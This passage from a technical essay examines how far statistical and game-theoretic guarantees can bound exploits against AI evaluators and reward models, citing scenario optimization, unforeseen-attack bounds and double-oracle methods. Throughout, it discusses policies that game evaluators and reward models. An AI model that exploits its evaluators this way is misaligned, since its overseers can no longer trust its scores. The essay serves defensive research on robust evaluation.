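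so 677 sampled exploits are enough. If some set of weights satisfies all 677 constraints, the best such set will fail on at most 5% of new exploits from the same source, with 99.9% confidence. Extra confidence is cheap, because β appears inside a logarithm. Reducing β to one in ten billion raises N only to 1,322.

The rule simplifies an exact result that Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved in 2008. The exact condition is that

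the sum of C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i), for i from 0 to d − 1, is at most β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. In the rubric example this lowers the required number from 677 to 447. Nobody can improve the condition in general, since for one class of problems it gives the exact probability of a bad design.

With a single parameter, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as for failed attacks. For example, if a designer collects 61 exploits and sets the pass mark just above their highest score, then with 95% confidence at most 4.8% of new exploits from the same source will pass. This holds even though the designer used the exploits to set the mark. But if one exploit scored very high, honest work may fail too.

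The proof depends on convexity. A constraint is convex if any weighted average of two designs that satisfy it also satisfies it. In a convex problem with d parameters, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. So at most ten of the 677 exploits determine the rubric's weights, and the other 667 or more act like fresh tests that the rubric has passed.

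Outcome rewards, like those in the coding task with three outcomes, are also a convex design, because a strategy's average score is linear in the rewards. Most repairs to evaluators are not convex designs. A test suite either contains a test or does not, and there is no halfway point between two wordings of a criterion. If two neural networks both reject an exploit, a network with the average of their parameters may accept it. Even if reward models were convex designs, the exact condition would require about 160 billion sampled attacks for a model with 8 billion parameters at ε = 0.05.

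### A guarantee that arrives after the repair

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, extended the approach to designs of any kind. In a non-convex problem, every sampled constraint may help determine the solution, so the designer cannot calculate the required number of samples in advance. Instead, the designer finishes the repair and then finds k, the number of sampled attacks that would have been enough to produce the same evaluator. The share of new attacks that succeed is then, with confidence 1 − β, at most

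ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N × C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k)).

With 1,000 attacks and β at one in a million, the limit is 5.4% if six attacks are enough, 7.7% if it takes eleven, and about 32% if it takes 100.

One way to find k is to remove the attacks one at a time and repeat the repair after each removal. If the repair produces the same evaluator, the attack stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The number of attacks left at the end is k. This can take as many repairs as there are attacks. The result doesn't have to be the smallest possible k, since a larger k makes the guarantee weaker but still valid.

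The limit is smaller when repairs are broad. A fixer keeps k small if it blocks a whole class of exploits after seeing one example, as when it moves the tests into a separate container. If it instead writes a separate rule for each exploit, the resulting evaluator depends on almost every attack, and the limit approaches 100%.

The theorem still has conditions that repair loops rarely meet. The same attacks must always lead to the same evaluator, so a language model acting as fixer would have to work without randomness. The finished evaluator must block every sampled attack. The attacks must also be independent draws from one source, whereas in a hacker-fixer loop the hacker designs each attack in response to the latest repair.

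### Attackers that react to the new design

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, let the attacks depend on the design. The designer deploys an evaluator, samples the attacks it provokes, finds the best design against that sample, and deploys the new one. After any single round, the scenario guarantee covers only the attacks that the previous evaluator provoked, so Zhu and Han look for a fixed point, a design that is the best choice against the attacks it provokes.

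Suppose again that the evaluator uses a pass mark, and that the best exploit scores 0.4 plus half the current mark. Each round, the designer moves the mark to that score. Starting from 0.4, the mark rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and settles at 0.8. If honest work scores above 0.8, the resulting evaluator works even against attackers who respond to it. But if attackers can always score 0.05 more than the current mark, the mark keeps rising until honest work fails too.

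The process settles in the first case because moving the mark by one unit moves the attackers' best score by only half a unit. Zhu and Han prove convergence under a general version of this condition, which limits how strongly the design affects the attacks. They also require that a small change to the design only slightly changes how often the attacks succeed against any given design. But when a repair blocks one exploit, a capable attacker often switches to an unrelated one, so a small change to the evaluator can change the attacks completely.

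Zhu and Han tested their method on a classifier that screens prompts for attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules. In their numerical experiments, the classifier and the attacks against it reached a stable state.

### Bounding the loss from an unforeseen attack

Learning theory offers a guarantee that does not depend on how often each attack occurs. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) examines how much worse a classifier can do when it faces an attacker with more options than the one it was trained against.

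Let S(x) be the modified versions of an input x that the attacker could choose from in training, and let T(x) be a larger set that contains them all. L_S is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst version in S(x), and L_T is the average loss when it picks the worst in T(x). The classifier works in two stages: a feature extractor h turns the input into a list of numbers, and a second stage turns these into a label. The variation is

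V(h, T) = the average over inputs of the largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂), for any x₁ and x₂ in T(x).

The theorem then states that

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T).

Here σ limits how fast the second stage's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The worst version in S(x) and the worst version in T(x) both belong to T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the variation, which is the largest such distance between any two versions in T(x). If ρ × σ is 2 and the variation is 0.1, the extra options add at most 0.2 to the loss.

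Calculating V(h, T) in this formula requires knowing the unforeseen attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal avoid this requirement with an expansion function, which converts the variation over the known attacks into a limit on the variation over the unknown ones. They prove that such a function exists for certain linear feature extractors and for attacks that limit the size of the pixel changes. If training included no attacks, no such function exists in general, because the variation over the known attacks is then zero for every feature extractor and gives no information about the unknown ones.

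For neural networks, the paper has measurements but no proof. In hundreds of image classifiers, the variation over a larger set of pixel changes stayed below a modest multiple of the variation over the set used in training. The paper lists as a limitation that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general, and adds that the bound can be quite loose.

The theorem did suggest a useful change to training, penalizing variation along with errors. The table gives the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One was trained on small changes to every pixel, and the other on changes of limited total size. In the last column, the attacker picks the most damaging of several kinds of attack for each image.

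| Training | Unmodified images (%) | Trained attack (%) | All attacks together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, with the variation penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| Limited total change | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| The same, with the variation penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |

The penalty helped against the unforeseen attacks, but accuracy against all of them together stayed below 13%. Accuracy on unmodified images also dropped by 3 to 10 points. The bound can mislead, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has no variation and loses no accuracy to unforeseen attacks, but is useless even without them.

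To apply the theorem to a reward model, a designer could let x be a useless answer and T(x) the set of rewritten versions that are just as useless. The reward model should give them all low scores, but someone would have to check that no rewriting had made the answer good. The designer would also have to show that if the training attacks barely change the reward model's features, other rewritings barely change them either. The results of Tamber and colleagues are discouraging here, since plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time after training against several other kinds of edit.

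Programs allow a better choice of features, such as the outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Renaming variables then doesn't change the features. But changing a single character can alter every output, so the number of changed characters is useless as a measure of similarity. A program that fails only on other inputs would also have the same features as a correct one.

An adaptive attacker can escape the guarantee more simply, because it doesn't have to start from a known useless answer. To cover every exploit, T(x) would have to contain every useless answer. If the variation over that set were small, the reward model would already represent all useless answers in nearly the same way, and its designer would hardly need the theorem.

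### Searching for the best response

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability accounts for every strategy an opponent could use. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the average result a player can guarantee by playing the best possible strategy. Exploitability is how far the player's average result falls below that value when the opponent plays a best response. If exploitability is zero, no opponent strategy, including one nobody has thought of yet, can push the player's average result below the value of the game.

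Suppose an evaluator has time for only one of three checks, A, B and C, on each attempt. A policy has three exploits, and each earns one point unless the evaluator runs the matching check. The designer does best by having the evaluator pick one check at random, with equal probability. Every exploit then earns 2/3 of a point on average, so the value of the game to the policy is 2/3.

With three exploits, a designer can work this out directly. When there are too many strategies to write down, the double-oracle method builds the lists gradually. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it to plan routes for a robot avoiding hidden sensors. Each player starts with a single strategy. In each round, the method solves the game for the strategies listed so far, which usually gives each player a random mixture of them. It then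 finds each player's best response, out of all possible strategies, to the other's mixture and adds it to that player's list. It stops when neither best response is new.

With the three checks, the method might start from check A and exploit A. The policy's best response to check A is exploit B, so the designer adds check B. Running each check half the time limits both exploits to an average of 1/2 point. Exploit C still earns a full point, so the designer adds check C, and the method stops at the correct value of 2/3.

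The best responses also show how close the method is to the answer. The policy's best response to the half-and-half mixture of A and B earns 1, so the value of the game to the policy is at most 1. The designer's best response to the policy's mixture gives a lower limit in the same way. A designer who only needs an approximate answer can stop once the two limits are close enough.

In one test, the robot's opponent could choose among 328 sensor placements. The method stopped after 47 rounds, so it had listed at most 48 of the placements. It took 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104.2 seconds.

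McMahan and colleagues prove that the method reaches an equilibrium. With finitely many strategies, it must eventually stop adding new ones. When it does, neither player's best response improves on the current mixture, so no other strategy can either. This conclusion requires the search to find a true best response. If the search misses exploit C, the method stops early and gives a value of 1/2, which no plan can achieve with one check per attempt. A policy that finds exploit C earns twice that value.

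The search is exact in the robot problem, because a standard algorithm finds the best route for any mixture of sensor positions. Exact search is harder in games with many moves. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that the conventional calculation has to go through the entire game tree. Nobody has an exact search for essays or programs.

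A language model told to cheat, or an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, may find a response far worse than the best one, so its score gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Nine rounds of attacking and retraining KataGo followed the same pattern as the double-oracle method, but with trained attackers in place of true best responses. New attackers could still beat the retrained KataGo.

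### Tuning to one opponent

A designer who focuses on making one known exploit earn nothing is playing a best response to that exploit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much such a response loses against other opponents in two-player Texas hold'em poker. They typically observed a program for 5 million hands, built a model of its play, and calculated a best response to the model.

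They then looked for a compromise, which they call a restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts most. At p = 1 it is the ordinary best response, and at p = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy, which does not depend on the model. They set p for each opponent so that the exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand (the small bet is the fixed stake in the early rounds). The table gives winnings in the same unit, in which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

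| Strategy | Against its target | Worst result against the other programs | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Best response to A80 | +1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Restricted response to A80 | +293 | −29 | +46 |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −231 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | +85 | −23 | +43 |

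Each of the three best responses beat its target by the widest margin but lost on average. A60 is a failed program that loses to almost any sensible strategy, yet the best responses to the six other programs all lost to it. The restricted responses won between a third and three quarters less against their targets than the best responses did, but their worst losses were small. An approximate equilibrium strategy lost to none of the programs and won 56 on average, but beat A60 by only 93.

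Small differences between opponents mattered too. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 against it, while the best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, about 30% less. With restricted responses, using the one for S1399 against S1239 reduced winnings by only 6.

Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted response wins at least as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. However, they had to calculate exploitability in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and has about 6 billion states instead of almost 10^18. An opponent that exploits the differences between those hands may win more than the calculated limit.

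The evaluator with three checks faces the same choice if most cheating so far has used exploit A.

| How often the evaluator runs checks A, B and C | Exploit A earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 53%, 23%, 23% | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |

If the evaluator gives exploit A no reward, B and C can still earn full marks. The plan in the middle row reduces what A earns, while the best response gains only 0.10. The conflict exists because the evaluator can run only one check per attempt, so a designer who can run all three avoids it. A fourth exploit that none of the checks detects would earn a full point under every plan, and the designer could not tell from the calculation that it exists.

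### Premises and breaking points

| Guarantee | Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| After n failed attacks, the success rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence | New attacks are independent, come from the same procedure and face the same evaluator | An attacker that knows more, has different ideas or searches again after a repair |
| A design that satisfies N sampled constraints fails on at most a share ε of new ones | Independent samples from one source, and either a convex design with few parameters or a repair that depends on few of the attacks | An attacker that changes its methods in response to the new design |
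| An unforeseen attack adds at most ρ × σ × V(h, T) to the loss | The attack leaves the right verdict unchanged, and the features move little under it | An exploit unlike any version of the answers used in training |
| No strategy earns more than the value of the game | A true best-response search over every possible strategy | A strategy that the search misses or the model of the game leaves out |
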